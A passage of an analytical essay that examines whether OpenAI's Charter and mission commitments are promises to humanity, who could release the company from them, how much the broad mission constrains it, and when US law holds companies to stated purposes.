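Another argument against requiring acceptance draws on the work of Adolf Reinach, an early twentieth-century German philosopher, and challenges Margaret Gilbert's theory that promisor and promisee make a promise together. Some promises depend on an answer, such as "I'll sell you the car if you agree to the price", but others don't. Suppose a student tells her flatmate, "I promise to finish this chapter by Friday", and he keeps cooking without a word. She has still made it harder for herself to back out, and on Friday he can reasonably ask where the chapter is. If he finds the promise a nuisance, he can release her from it, so he doesn't need a separate power to accept it.

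This seems right about the flatmate, but it doesn't remove the difficulty in humanity's case. If release is what protects people from unwelcome promises, then people who can't release the promisor are unprotected.

De Kenessey's *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation* takes a position between these views. It treats a promise as a proposal for a joint decision about what the speaker will do. The proposal stands unless an addressee successfully challenges it, and silence counts as agreement because the others were ready to object and didn't. This works for a few people talking together, but it works badly for eight billion people, most of whom don't know that a proposal has been made.

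Roth allows that a politician's promise to the electorate may be an exception that binds without acceptance, but he suspects that the politician would not owe its fulfilment to the voters in the usual way. So the lack of acceptance probably doesn't void OpenAI's commitments, but it makes it unclear to whom OpenAI owes them.

### Four ways to understand a promise "to humanity"

OpenAI's commitment to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all could be a promise to humanity as a single group or a separate promise to each person. It could also be a promise to a particular party, such as a donor or a state, for humanity's benefit. Or it could be a vow, which doesn't have to be made to anyone.

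| Reading | Whom a breach wrongs | Who may complain | Who may release the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| One promise to a group | Humanity as a body | Whoever has authority to speak for it | The group, if it had a procedure |
| A promise to each person | Every person separately | Anyone, on their own behalf | Each person, from their own claim only |
| A promise to a donor or state | The donor or state, and arguably the beneficiaries | The donor or state, and perhaps the beneficiaries | The donor or state, perhaps only with the beneficiaries' agreement |
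| A vow | Nobody in particular | Anyone may criticise, but nobody has a special claim | Nobody, unless the vow comes with rules for release |

The group reading is closest to OpenAI's wording, since the OpenAI Charter describes a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, but it is also the hardest to make sense of. A parliament or a company can receive a promise because it has rules about what counts as its decision. Humanity has no such rules, so on this reading the promisee exists but can't do what promisees do, such as accept a promise or release someone from it.

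If OpenAI made a separate promise to each person, nobody has to speak for humanity as a whole. A farmer in Malawi could complain in her own name that OpenAI had used AGI to enrich a few people. She could also waive her own claim, but not anyone else's. She could therefore decline her share of AGI's benefits, but waiving her claim under the stop-and-assist clause wouldn't free OpenAI to keep competing. If even one other person hadn't waived the clause, OpenAI would break its promise to that person by continuing to compete.

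Future people pose a further difficulty for this reading, since nobody can hear or refuse a promise before being born. The simplest answer is that they gain a claim at birth, much as Shiffrin's newborn does. In that case, even if everyone alive today released a lab from its promise, the lab would be bound again when the next person was born.

On the third reading, the promise is made to someone else for humanity's benefit, like a promise to a dying man to look after his children. Someone who makes that promise and then neglects the children lets him down, and most people would say she wrongs the children too. This reading fits OpenAI's legal papers better than its Charter, because OpenAI filed those papers with a state and took donors' money on the basis of its charitable purpose. It also gives the promise a recipient who can respond to it.

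But the person who received the promise may not be the one who can release the lab from it. Under the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, a sworn promise ends when "the person for whose benefit the oath was made" remits it. By that rule, a donor to OpenAI couldn't waive a promise made for humanity's benefit, and OpenAI would have to ask humanity. The rule seems sensible. If a woman promised her brother that she would look after his children, he could probably release her the next day, but not once the children had come to depend on her.

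The vow reading resembles an idea of Thomas Hobbes's. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, he distinguished between transferring a right to certain people and renouncing it without caring who benefits. He thought that a person who does either must not get in the way of those who benefit. A lab that gave up any right to use AGI for a small group would be renouncing that right in roughly Hobbes's sense.

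The drawback of the vow reading is that nobody has a special complaint when the lab breaks its word. Leib (2024), in *Contract as Vow or Oath*, thinks philosophers exaggerate this, since many vows have had real beneficiaries. Spouses make their vows to each other. In Song dynasty China, sworn "blood brothers" vowed that if one of them became rich, he would share his wealth with the others, which is similar to what OpenAI says about AGI. But the blood brothers knew each other and exchanged their vows, so these cases show that a vow can have a promisee but don't show that the public is one.

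No reading fits everything OpenAI has published. The third is best for its 2015 dedication of its property. The second seems best for the Charter's commitments, because it explains why someone with no connection to OpenAI could still have a complaint, and it doesn't require humanity to be a single agent. The second reading also makes release extremely difficult.

### A worked case

Suppose OpenAI wants to drop the stop-and-assist clause and asks the whole world for permission. In round numbers, 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people are too young to answer. Of the 6 billion adults, 4 billion agree, 1 billion refuse and 1 billion don't reply.

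If a single refusal blocks release, a billion refusals leave OpenAI bound by its promise. A better campaign wouldn't help much. Even if each adult had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that none of the 6 billion refused would be (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(6 × 10⁹) ≈ e⁻⁶, or about a quarter of one percent. The children still wouldn't have agreed. So this rule makes the promise impossible to waive in practice, and it lets one confused or spiteful person hold OpenAI to a commitment that might have become dangerous for everyone.

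If a majority is enough, the result depends on who counts. Suppose 4 billion people, two-thirds of all adults, support releasing OpenAI from its promise. OpenAI would win a vote among adults, but it would lose if children counted in the total, because 4 billion is exactly half of all living people, just short of a majority. If future generations also counted, no vote could succeed.

A worse problem with majority rule is that it could fail the people who most need the promise. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to avoiding uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and the people with most to fear from such uses are likely to be outvoted. If a majority could release OpenAI, it could do so in return for a larger share of the benefits.

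At the opposite extreme, contract law once let one joint promisee cancel a debt owed to all of them, so one business partner could bind the rest, according to Page's *The Law Of Contracts*. Applied to a promise to humanity, this rule would let Sam Altman release OpenAI, because he is one of the promisees. Page notes that equity, a separate body of law meant to correct unfair results, made an exception when a promisee had colluded with the promisor to cheat the others. The old rule made some sense for partners, who had chosen each other, but people don't choose the rest of humanity.

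If an official may decide whether to release OpenAI from its promise, OpenAI has to persuade one person. The official would weigh the billion refusals as evidence, but they would no longer block release. Only this rule makes release possible without making it far too easy, provided the official is independent and has the authority to speak for everyone else.

### Is a promise nobody can waive still a promise?

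If a promisee must be able to waive a promise, and humanity can't waive anything, then OpenAI never made humanity a promise. But if OpenAI did make one, it seems to be bound by it forever, even if everyone would be better off without it.

In *Promises without release*, Pruss (2015) gives reasons to doubt that every promise must be waivable. In one example, a manager promises to fire an employee who is inexcusably late for one more meeting with senior management. The promise would be pointless if the employee could release the manager from it after turning up late. In the other, someone promises to argue a friend out of her cynicism if she ever loses her ideals. Once she is cynical, she will want to avoid the lecture, but that is when the promise is meant to apply. Pruss suggests that most promises contain an unspoken "unless you don't want me to", but that some don't.

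Shiffrin is less sure. She imagines a parent who commits to setting up a trust for a child whatever the child says later, and wonders whether this is a promise or something more like a vow of honour. A pledge to humanity isn't quite like any of these cases. OpenAI didn't design its commitments to resist the public's later wishes, but the public has no way of expressing them.

In a closer comparison, a woman promises to look after a friend's dog, and the friend then falls into a coma. The friend can't release her now, but nobody would conclude that she never promised. Someone can have a right without being able to use it, so the first half of the dilemma fails.

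The second half is a real problem but less alarming than it sounds, because a promise creates a pro tanto obligation, which a serious enough reason can outweigh. If keeping the stop-and-assist clause would mean handing AGI to a reckless government, OpenAI shouldn't keep it, even if no one has released the company from it. Unlike a release, this exception would be temporary. OpenAI would owe people an explanation during the emergency, and the obligation would be back in force afterward. A lab that wants to end a commitment permanently needs something more, and it might try four arguments.

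### Four ways a lab might be free

The first possibility is that someone else can release the lab on humanity's behalf. People already accept this when a guardian settles a child's legal claim, though the guardian can't do so as a favour to the other side. Leib describes how rabbis similarly came to annul vows, partly because they thought people badly needed a way out. Under canon law, a bishop or parish priest can dispense someone from a private vow, but only for a just cause and without injuring rights that others have acquired.

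Canon law also allows only the Apostolic See, meaning the pope and his offices, to release someone from an oath when doing so would harm people who refuse to waive it. The more people stand to lose against their will, the higher the authority has to be. Humanity has no such authority. The closest is probably the United Nations General Assembly, where only governments vote.

A lab could argue instead that humanity would agree to release it if anyone could ask. Doctors reason this way when they operate on an unconscious patient, because they can't wait and nearly everyone wants to live. But a lab usually has time to ask at least some people, and there is no comparable agreement about AI. The lab would also have billions of dollars at stake in the answer it was guessing.

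A deeper objection is that if the power to decide belongs to the promisee, a good guess about what she would decide doesn't replace her decision. A man who borrows a book and promises to return it on Tuesday may know that the owner wouldn't mind if he kept it until Friday, but he should still ask. So hypothetical consent may excuse a lab in an emergency, when the answer is obvious and there is no time to consult anyone, but it can't cancel a commitment permanently.

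Third, the lab might argue that every promise has an unstated condition about changed circumstances. Under canon law, a sworn promise lapses if circumstances change so that keeping it becomes evil or "entirely indifferent", or "impedes a greater good". The last condition is too lenient for an AI lab, which could nearly always describe its own success as the greater good.

A stricter version would excuse the lab only if circumstances changed in ways it couldn't have foreseen, and the Charter's text weakens OpenAI's case for that excuse. In 2018 OpenAI already expected to need "substantial resources" and feared a race, so neither the cost of AI nor the race could free it. OpenAI also knew how to qualify its commitments, since it warned that it would probably publish less research, but it gave no similar warning that it might keep competing. An unforeseen change could still count, for example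 if a government took over every AGI project and forbade the labs to cooperate.

The last argument is that a promise expires when its purpose is gone. Riedener and Schwind give the example of a violinist who promises her neighbour not to play on Sundays. The promise was for his sake, so her obligation weakens as he goes deaf over the years and stops benefiting from it. This is the most convincing of the four arguments, because it doesn't require anyone to speak for the neighbour.

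Loss of purpose won't free OpenAI from the influence commitment, since people will care whether AGI benefits them for as long as there are people and AGI. The stop-and-assist clause is more vulnerable because it was meant to prevent a rushed race. If six labs were within a few months of AGI, and the other five would carry on whatever OpenAI did, stopping might no longer slow anything down, and OpenAI could argue that the clause had lost its purpose.

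But losing one way to serve a purpose doesn't remove the purpose. Riedener and Schwind hold that a promisor may sometimes do something other than what they promised, if the point of the promise clearly supports the alternative at least as strongly. A woman who has promised to wear a red jacket so that a friend can find her in a crowd can wear an equally bright yellow one, as long as she tells him. Canon law has almost the same rule for private vows. The person who made the vow can replace the promised work with a better or equal one, but needs a higher authority's permission for a lesser one.

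So if stopping had become useless, OpenAI would owe the public some other serious step against racing, such as sharing its safety research with the leading lab or agreeing to a joint slowdown. It could make that change without permission if the new step were clearly as good. But Riedener and Schwind warn that very different benefits often can't be ranked, and then the promisor has to ask the promisee. A lab that replaced a promise to stop with a promise of cheap access to its models would be making that kind of exchange.

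### Can a state's attorney general release a lab for everyone?

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, is the only official who has formally claimed to represent humanity in this dispute. In October 2025 the Delaware Department of Justice announced that she had issued a "Statement of No Objection" to OpenAI's restructuring. If she speaks for humanity, then humanity might seem to have released OpenAI from its promise.

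The first problem with this argument is that declining to object is not the same as releasing someone from a promise, just as a lender who decides not to sue hasn't cancelled the debt. Jennings also made it a condition that the mission and the Charter's principles stay in place, and wrote of an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable". At most, she accepted a new corporate structure for carrying out the old commitments.

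But if a future attorney general did try to release OpenAI from the Charter, the argument for allowing it would be that representatives don't always need the consent of the people they represent. A court, for example, can appoint a guardian whom the child has never met. Delaware law gives the state's attorney general a duty to OpenAI's beneficiaries, and the office has staff, legal powers and access to information that the public lacks. During the 2025 review, Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and few people elsewhere could have examined the plan so closely.

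The case against is stronger. Delaware has about a million people, and only its voters can remove its attorney general. California's attorney general also reviewed the plan, but the two states together have only roughly half a percent of the world's population. An attorney general will naturally think first of the people who elected her. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed the agreement because it left OpenAI under a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Americans are a much smaller group than the humanity in OpenAI's mission, and the two groups' interests could conflict, for instance over whether to share AGI with other countries.

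OpenAI also chose to incorporate in Delaware, as many American companies do. Its choice determined which state's official would speak for humanity, to whom the promise was made. If that official could waive the promise as well as enforce it, a company could make a pledge to the whole world and then look for the state whose official was most likely to release it.

OpenAI also can't treat the rest of the world's silence as consent. On de Kenessey's account, a promisor can propose to withdraw a promise, and the others can agree by not objecting. But Not For Private Gain did object, telling both attorneys general that removing the nonprofit's control would violate a duty to its beneficiaries, whom it identified as the public. OpenAI later dropped that part of the plan. The campaigners had no more authority to speak for humanity than Jennings did, but they didn't need any to refuse on their own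 behalf, as anyone can. One unanswered objection is enough to show that silence isn't agreement.

The attorney general's power therefore fits the third reading best. Delaware can give up its own claim against OpenAI and decide not to enforce its law, but not any claims that OpenAI's Charter may have given people in Lagos or Jakarta.

OpenAI could have made this easier by stating in the Charter who could change its commitments, and how. It might have named a panel drawn from many countries, with public hearings and a duty to consider people too young to take part. A panel that OpenAI designed would not be fully independent, but the problem would be smaller if OpenAI set it up before knowing which commitments it would want to escape. Altman has since written that "key decisions about AI" should come from democratic processes and not only from the labs. Releasing a lab from a promise to everyone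 seems to be such a decision.

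## Can a mission as broad as "benefit all of humanity" be broken or rewritten?

Even if nobody can release OpenAI from its commitments, it could avoid them in two easier ways. It could say that "benefits all of humanity" is too broad to rule anything out, or it could keep the words and change what it means by them.

### Vague, flexible or empty?

"Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from everyone else, but a woman who is six foot four is clearly tall. A duty can be flexible without being vague. Someone who promises a tenth of their income to charity can choose the charity, but they break the promise if they give nothing. An empty statement requires nothing. "We will share our work when we think it appropriate" comes close to being empty, because the speaker alone decides what is appropriate.

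Many people suspect that appeals to humanity or the public interest are empty, but the concept of the public interest has proved usable in practice. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, repeat the legal scholar Mike Feintuck's worry that the public interest can seem an "empty vessel", which people fill with whatever values they like. Governments and AI companies all endorse it, which hides how little they agree on what it requires. *Impact Matters!* (2026), a paper on auditing AI projects, accepts that there is no universally shared definition but notes that the idea has proved its value in court cases and public administration, which would be hard to explain if it had no content.

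OpenAI's mission sentence also has content, though some parts are more definite than others. "Ensure" sets a high standard but leaves OpenAI free to choose its methods. "Benefits" is easy to apply to a cure for malaria or a new plague, but hard to apply to a chatbot that saves a worker time and later replaces her. "All of humanity" could mean each person or humankind taken together. OpenAI's tax returns used to say "humanity as a whole", which fits the collective meaning better, so the current wording arguably offers individuals more. Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave out "all", and Anthropic's "long term benefit" also allows for short-term losses.

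OpenAI has used other phrases that are more specific. "Unduly concentrate power" is vague, but helping someone stage a coup would be a clear case. "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is fairly precise, because a company either has to earn money for investors or it doesn't. The weakest is the 2015 line about seeking to open-source technology "when applicable", which requires almost nothing, although a company that never tried would still have broken it.

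### Testing the mission on real decisions

"Benefits all of humanity" has at least four reasonable readings. It could mean that every person ends up better off than they would have been without AGI, that humanity's gains outweigh its losses, that everyone can use AGI, or that everyone gets a fair share of the gains. An act clearly breaches the mission if it conflicts with all four readings and is clearly allowed if it conflicts with none.

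Suppose everyone could use AGI, and it made 7 billion people much richer but 1 billion slightly poorer. People could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI had achieved its mission. If a hundred people kept AGI to themselves and ruined everyone else, OpenAI would clearly have failed.

| Decision | Compatible with the mission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving Elon Musk full control of OpenAI (which OpenAI refused to do in 2017) | No | Everyone's benefit would depend on one man's goodwill |
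| Adding GPT-4's vision to an app for blind people | Yes | Some people gain and nobody obviously loses |
| Holding back GPT-2 in 2019 | Disputed | Caution against access |
| Working with the Pentagon | Disputed | Security for some people, danger for others |
| Ending the profit cap in 2025 | Disputed | More capital against a smaller public share of very large profits |

The story about Musk comes from OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published while he was suing the company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted majority equity and full control, partly to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. Even if a kind owner might have shared the benefits with everyone, leaving that to one family's goodwill would not have *ensured* it on any of the four readings.

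In the disputed cases, much depends on facts that nobody knows yet. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* mentions the criticism OpenAI faced over its Pentagon deal. A defender could say the deal helps protect a democracy, and a critic could reply that the people American weapons are used against are part of humanity too.

The profit cap allows a rough calculation. Let V be the total value that OpenAI has to share out and C the most that investors and staff could take under the cap. The nonprofit would have received V − C, or nothing if V was below C. It now owns 26% of the company, or 0.26V. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit until V reaches C/0.74, which is about 1.35 times C. Beyond that point the nonprofit does worse, and its loss grows with V. (This ignores the nonprofit's own capped stake and any later change in the 26%.)

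C was very large. Ebrahim puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment of $1 billion. OpenAI can also reply that V would have been much smaller if it had kept the cap and failed to raise the money it needed. But the mission is about AGI, and a system that outperforms people at most valuable work could push V past the threshold.

### What OpenAI owes when the mission is unclear

Suppose a teacher promises a prize to the most deserving pupil. Two fair judges could choose different winners. But the teacher breaks his promise if he picks a name without reading the essays, or if he gives the prize to his nephew because they are related, even if the nephew's essay is the best.

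A lab with a vague mission has similar duties. It has to pursue the aim in good faith, which means at least asking who will gain and who will lose before it makes a major decision. An honest mistake about the consequences doesn't break the mission. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it was unsure what releasing them would do to society. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry".

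The lab also has to avoid acting on motives it has ruled out. OpenAI wrote in its founding announcement, which Latsonas quotes, that as a nonprofit its aim was "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". OpenAI could still earn money under that aim, just as a charitable hospital can charge patients and pay its surgeons well. But the hospital shouldn't choose an operation because a surgeon profits from it. Delaware law now requires OpenAI's directors to weigh shareholders' interests in most decisions outside safety and security, so they have to consider a motive that OpenAI once ruled out.

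Outsiders can rarely see a lab's motives, so the lab should also give its reasons. Altman accepted part of this duty when he pledged, in the 2026 document, to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles. That pledge is one of the firmest in the document. However vague the five principles are, OpenAI would clearly break its word if it dropped one without telling anyone.

Cohen and Suzor doubt that companies' explanations and consultations are enough, because the company usually controls the agenda. They think the public also needs independent information, ways to organise, and a separation of powers that lets people challenge a decision. This seems right for a mission that can be read in four ways, because a lab may sincerely choose the reading that suits it best and is unlikely to notice that it has done so unless someone argues with it.

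### Whose meaning counts?

OpenAI's name shows why it matters who decides what a pledge means. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI argued that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". As evidence, it quoted a 2016 email to Musk from Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time. In the email, to which Musk replied "Yup", Sutskever wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

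The full sentence is less helpful to OpenAI. Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", according to VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*. So he expected this openness to attract researchers, though he didn't think it would last.

The fairest way to read a mission statement is as a reasonable hearer would have understood it at the time, given the words and what both sides knew. If the speaker's private meaning determined what the statement promised, OpenAI could attract people with one meaning and hold itself only to another. The audience's hopes can't determine it either, since somebody will always have taken "open" to mean that every model would be free forever. Musk had read the email, so he has little ground to complain about secrecy, but researchers who saw only OpenAI's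 public statements have more.

There is some evidence that people judge promises more by what the other person was relying on than by the exact words. In *Commitment and communication*, Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020) asked North Americans to judge short stories about broken promises. In one, Jack needs his €200 back by Monday to pay the rent. His friend Ben says, "I will definitely pay you back," and pays on Thursday. Participants trusted Ben no more than if he had said "before Monday". They were more forgiving when he did say "before Monday" but Jack didn't need the money until Friday.

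A second experiment partly qualified this result. In its scenario, a guest agrees to come to a party where everyone has to bring food, but he brings none. Participants were more likely to say he had broken a promise if he had actually said he would bring some, but there was no significant difference in whether they thought he owed an apology. Bonalumi and colleagues also note that exact words have special weight in legal texts. So the reasonable hearer's understanding matters most for OpenAI's announcements and Charter, while exact wording matters more for its certificate of incorporation.

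By this standard, OpenAI's retreat from publishing its research was a partial breach at most. In 2015 a reasonable hearer would have expected openness to be the norm, with some exceptions. In April 2018 OpenAI warned in its Charter that it would publish less. That was fair warning to anyone who joined or gave money afterward, but it couldn't change what OpenAI had led earlier supporters to expect.

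OpenAI's leaders also knew that saying they were committed to something was a strong claim. In November 2017 its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote privately that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (meaning a public benefit corporation). OpenAI says this is why it refused to make the commitment Musk wanted. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the judge cited the note alongside an email from two months earlier, in which Musk was told that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Whatever the note shows about how Musk was treated, OpenAI used "we commit" in its Charter only five months later, and very likely knew that the phrase carried weight.

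### "Safely" and "unconstrained"

OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission in its tax return. The remaining commitment to benefit humanity arguably still excludes AGI that kills people, but "safely" also covered the risks a lab takes along the way. If a lab released a system with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe and none occurred, it might benefit humanity without having done so safely. The word "ensure" excludes some of these risks, but only by implication.

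Ebrahim also argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards responsible for safety if neither board's mission mentions it. This is convincing, because a critic who can quote the word "safely" doesn't first have to win an argument about what "benefits" means. But he goes too far when he adds that the board "has apparently abandoned its mission of safety", since he also describes a safety committee with the power to halt releases.

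OpenAI hasn't stopped talking about safety. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles on its website. "Safe" and related words rose from 64 uses in 2022 to 687 in 2024, the tax year for which OpenAI cut "safely" from its mission. References to benefiting humanity never exceeded 18 a year. These are raw counts, so some of the rise may reflect how much OpenAI published. They suggest that the deletion wasn't part of a general silence about safety, but they don't measure how much safety influenced decisions.

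The phrase about financial return is different because it described OpenAI's situation. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) points out that the company had told investors it was "under no obligation" to make a profit. While that was so, the phrase was roughly true. Once OpenAI had promised investors a more conventional company, keeping the phrase would have been misleading, so OpenAI was right to remove it. But that doesn't settle the moral question, which is whether OpenAI was free to make the phrase false in the first place.

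### Do 500 million users show that the mission is working?

In the same letter, OpenAI said that it had "continued to deliver on its mission" through freely available AI, and that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT. If the mission is about access, this is evidence that OpenAI has kept to it, because a company that wanted to keep AI for a few people wouldn't give it away.

But 500 million was only about 6% of the world's population, and the number of users doesn't show how much they gain. More than a billion people smoke, for example, even though it harms them. Cohen and Suzor similarly argue that when companies poll their users, the majority's choice isn't the same as the public interest, because a majority may overlook harm to a minority. Ebrahim notes that several lawsuits accuse OpenAI's products of psychological manipulation and wrongful death. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't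 disprove those accusations, or show that AI benefits people who lose work to it without ever using it.

OpenAI gave better evidence in its 2024 post, which described Iceland's use of GPT-4 to help preserve Icelandic and a project that cut the cost of advice to farmers in Kenya and India a hundredfold. These examples at least identify who gained and what. Discussions of AI's benefits often leave out such details. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that witnesses mostly treated the benefits as a universal good without asking whether a small group might collect them.

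OpenAI's account of "benefit" has also changed. In the Charter, it largely meant avoiding harm and concentrated power. Altman's 2026 principles put more weight on access, empowerment and prosperity, and Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift toward economic gains and who shares in them. A month earlier, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) had called the mission "a multi-faceted endeavor" and listed faster medical breakthroughs and more personalised education among AI's possible benefits.

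Much of this reinterpretation is legitimate. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a father who tells his children to treat people fairly. They can follow his instruction while disagreeing with his examples of fairness, because he asked them to be fair rather than to copy his opinions. OpenAI can likewise learn that free tools help people more than published research does. Reinterpretation becomes suspicious when it counts whatever the company already wants to do as a benefit. Altman comes close to this when he attributes OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power to its "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity".

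### Can the strategy change while the aim stays the same?

OpenAI's main defence is that it has changed its methods but kept its goal. According to its 2025 letter, GPT-3 needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier, and donations could never have paid for what followed. A lab that relied only on donations might have kept its principles but had no influence on AGI. This argument is serious, but it depends on OpenAI having to be among the leaders, and under the OpenAI Charter, helping others to succeed also fulfils the mission.

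Latsonas compares OpenAI to a vegan called Ben, who lectures his friends for years about how eating meat endangers humanity. One Friday he orders a steak, saying he can achieve the same ends by changing a few other things in his life. He may have learned something new, but because he had presented veganism as necessary, his friends may suspect that he has simply become less strict.

Whether a speaker can change a stated method depends on whether they offered it as a reason to trust them. A taxi driver who says he will take the motorway to the airport can change his route if there is a traffic jam. But a babysitter who says she never drinks at work can't start drinking and explain that sobriety was only a strategy, because the parents relied on what she said when they left their child with her.

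OpenAI presented its nonprofit status more as a reason to trust it than as a means it was free to change. Altman said in 2017, in an interview Latsonas quotes, "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". That year, by OpenAI's account, its founders agreed that a for-profit structure would be the next phase. On a call in September, Musk said they had to find a way to make the change and "not lose moral high ground". The founders' private willingness to change the structure doesn't help OpenAI's case, because the public heard only the reassurance.

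It is also hard to call nonprofit control just a strategy, because OpenAI's own letter quotes former employees who described it as a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the mission. OpenAI did keep the nonprofit in charge in 2025, although Latsonas considers its remaining powers narrower. His comparison fits the profit cap better. If a promisor may replace a safeguard only with one that is at least as good, a 26% stake is an adequate replacement for the cap only if AGI makes less money than OpenAI's investors hope.

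## When does the law hold a company to its stated purpose?

American law rarely enforces a company's stated purpose directly. More often, a company faces legal trouble for misleading someone, and its mission statement is used as evidence. Charity law is stricter, but among the AI labs it covers only OpenAI's nonprofit, not the companies that sell AI.

### What counts as puffery

A café that advertises "the best coffee in the world" is legally safe even if its coffee is terrible, because nobody can prove the claim false and no sensible customer would rely on it. Lawyers call such claims puffery. But if the café says its coffee contains no pesticides, a customer can test the claim and might well buy the coffee because of it. That makes the claim actionable, meaning someone can sue over it.

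Judges mostly ask whether a statement is definite enough to be true or false, and whether a reasonable person would have given it weight in deciding what to buy. "We put safety first" usually fails both tests. Even a serious accident doesn't prove it false, since careful companies have accidents too, and buyers have little reason to give it weight when almost every company in a dangerous business says it.

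A company's other claims can turn a vague slogan into a claim of fact. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan was puffery on its own, but that it became a misleading claim of fact alongside advertisements comparing Papa John's sauce and dough with its rivals'. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

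A company also faces more legal risk if it knew facts that contradicted its statements. The coal producer Massey Energy told investors that safety was its priority and published injury rates to support this. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. Shareholders alleged that the injury rates were false and that managers knew how dangerous the mines were. A judge let the case proceed in 2012, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million. The shareholders could test the injury rates, unlike general talk about safety.

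### Codes of conduct in court

Mark Hurd, Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, resigned in 2010 after the company concluded that he had submitted inaccurate expense reports to conceal his relationship with a contractor. Hurd had publicly promoted the company's code of conduct, and a pension fund that owned shares argued that the code had misled investors about his behaviour. A federal appeals court ruled for Hewlett-Packard in 2017. The judges found that the code described how employees should behave and did not claim that they all behaved that way. They noted that regulators expect listed companies to publish such codes, so a ruling for the fund could have turned almost any misconduct into securities fraud.

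Signet, which owns the jewellery chains Kay and Zales, had less success defending a similar code. Its code said that it made employment decisions "solely" on the basis of ability and performance. Shareholders sued, citing sworn statements by many female employees that senior managers had demanded sex in return for promotions. A federal judge refused to dismiss the claim in 2018, because the code described how Signet made decisions and the women's statements directly contradicted that description. Signet settled for $240 million in 2020 without admitting wrongdoing, though the case also concerned its loans to customers.

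The closest comparison to an AI lab's mission is probably Goldman Sachs's statement to investors that "our clients' interests always come first". In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the bank of selling clients a mortgage investment without disclosing that a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose its contents. Goldman paid $550 million to settle, and its shareholders then sued over the statement about clients. In 2012 a judge declined to call the statement puffery, meaning a claim too vague for investors to rely on. But in 2021 the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the share price, and in 2023 an appeals court ended the class action on that basis.

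Like Goldman's line, OpenAI's "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" names someone whose interests supposedly outrank the owners' profits. An investor who sued over OpenAI's line might get past the first hearing by pointing to decisions that flatly contradicted it, but would then have to show that such a general sentence had affected the shares' value.

### Who may sue, and what they have to show

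| Route | Who may sue | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud | The SEC, and investors who bought or sold shares | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, made knowingly or recklessly; private investors also need reliance and a loss |
| A PBC's duty to balance | Shareholders above a threshold | Directors failed to balance profit, affected people and the stated benefit |
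| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them |
| State consumer law | The state's attorney general and, in many states, people who lost money | Much the same as under section 5, though details vary |

**Securities fraud.** Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so its statements to the market now carry more legal risk. If the registration statement, the document a company files before listing, contains a material falsehood, the company is liable even for an honest mistake to anyone who can trace their shares to the public offering. Listed companies usually have some statutory protection for their forecasts, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's aim of benefiting humanity in the long term is probably still puffery, but a statement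 about which tests it runs before releasing a model would not be.

Writing "we believe" doesn't fully protect a company from liability. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out how little it did to form that opinion. A lab that says it believes its models are safe could be liable if it didn't disclose that it had never checked.

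Securities law compensates investors for losses, so it is poorly suited to protecting humanity. If a lab abandoned its mission and its share price doubled, its shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

**Suits to enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose.** Delaware lets only shareholders sue over the balancing duty, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. So even if a company's stated benefit is humanity's welfare, people without enough shares can't sue to enforce the balancing duty.

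The threshold for suing is far lower for a listed company. At Anthropic, two hundred people with $10,000 of shares each, or $2 million in total, could bring a case together. OpenAI Group PBC is unlisted, so shareholders would need 2% of its shares. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit put OpenAI's value at over $1.4 trillion, which would make a 2% stake worth about $28 billion, 14,000 times the amount needed at Anthropic. Microsoft and a few other large investors could meet that threshold. The OpenAI Foundation could too, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be suing themselves.

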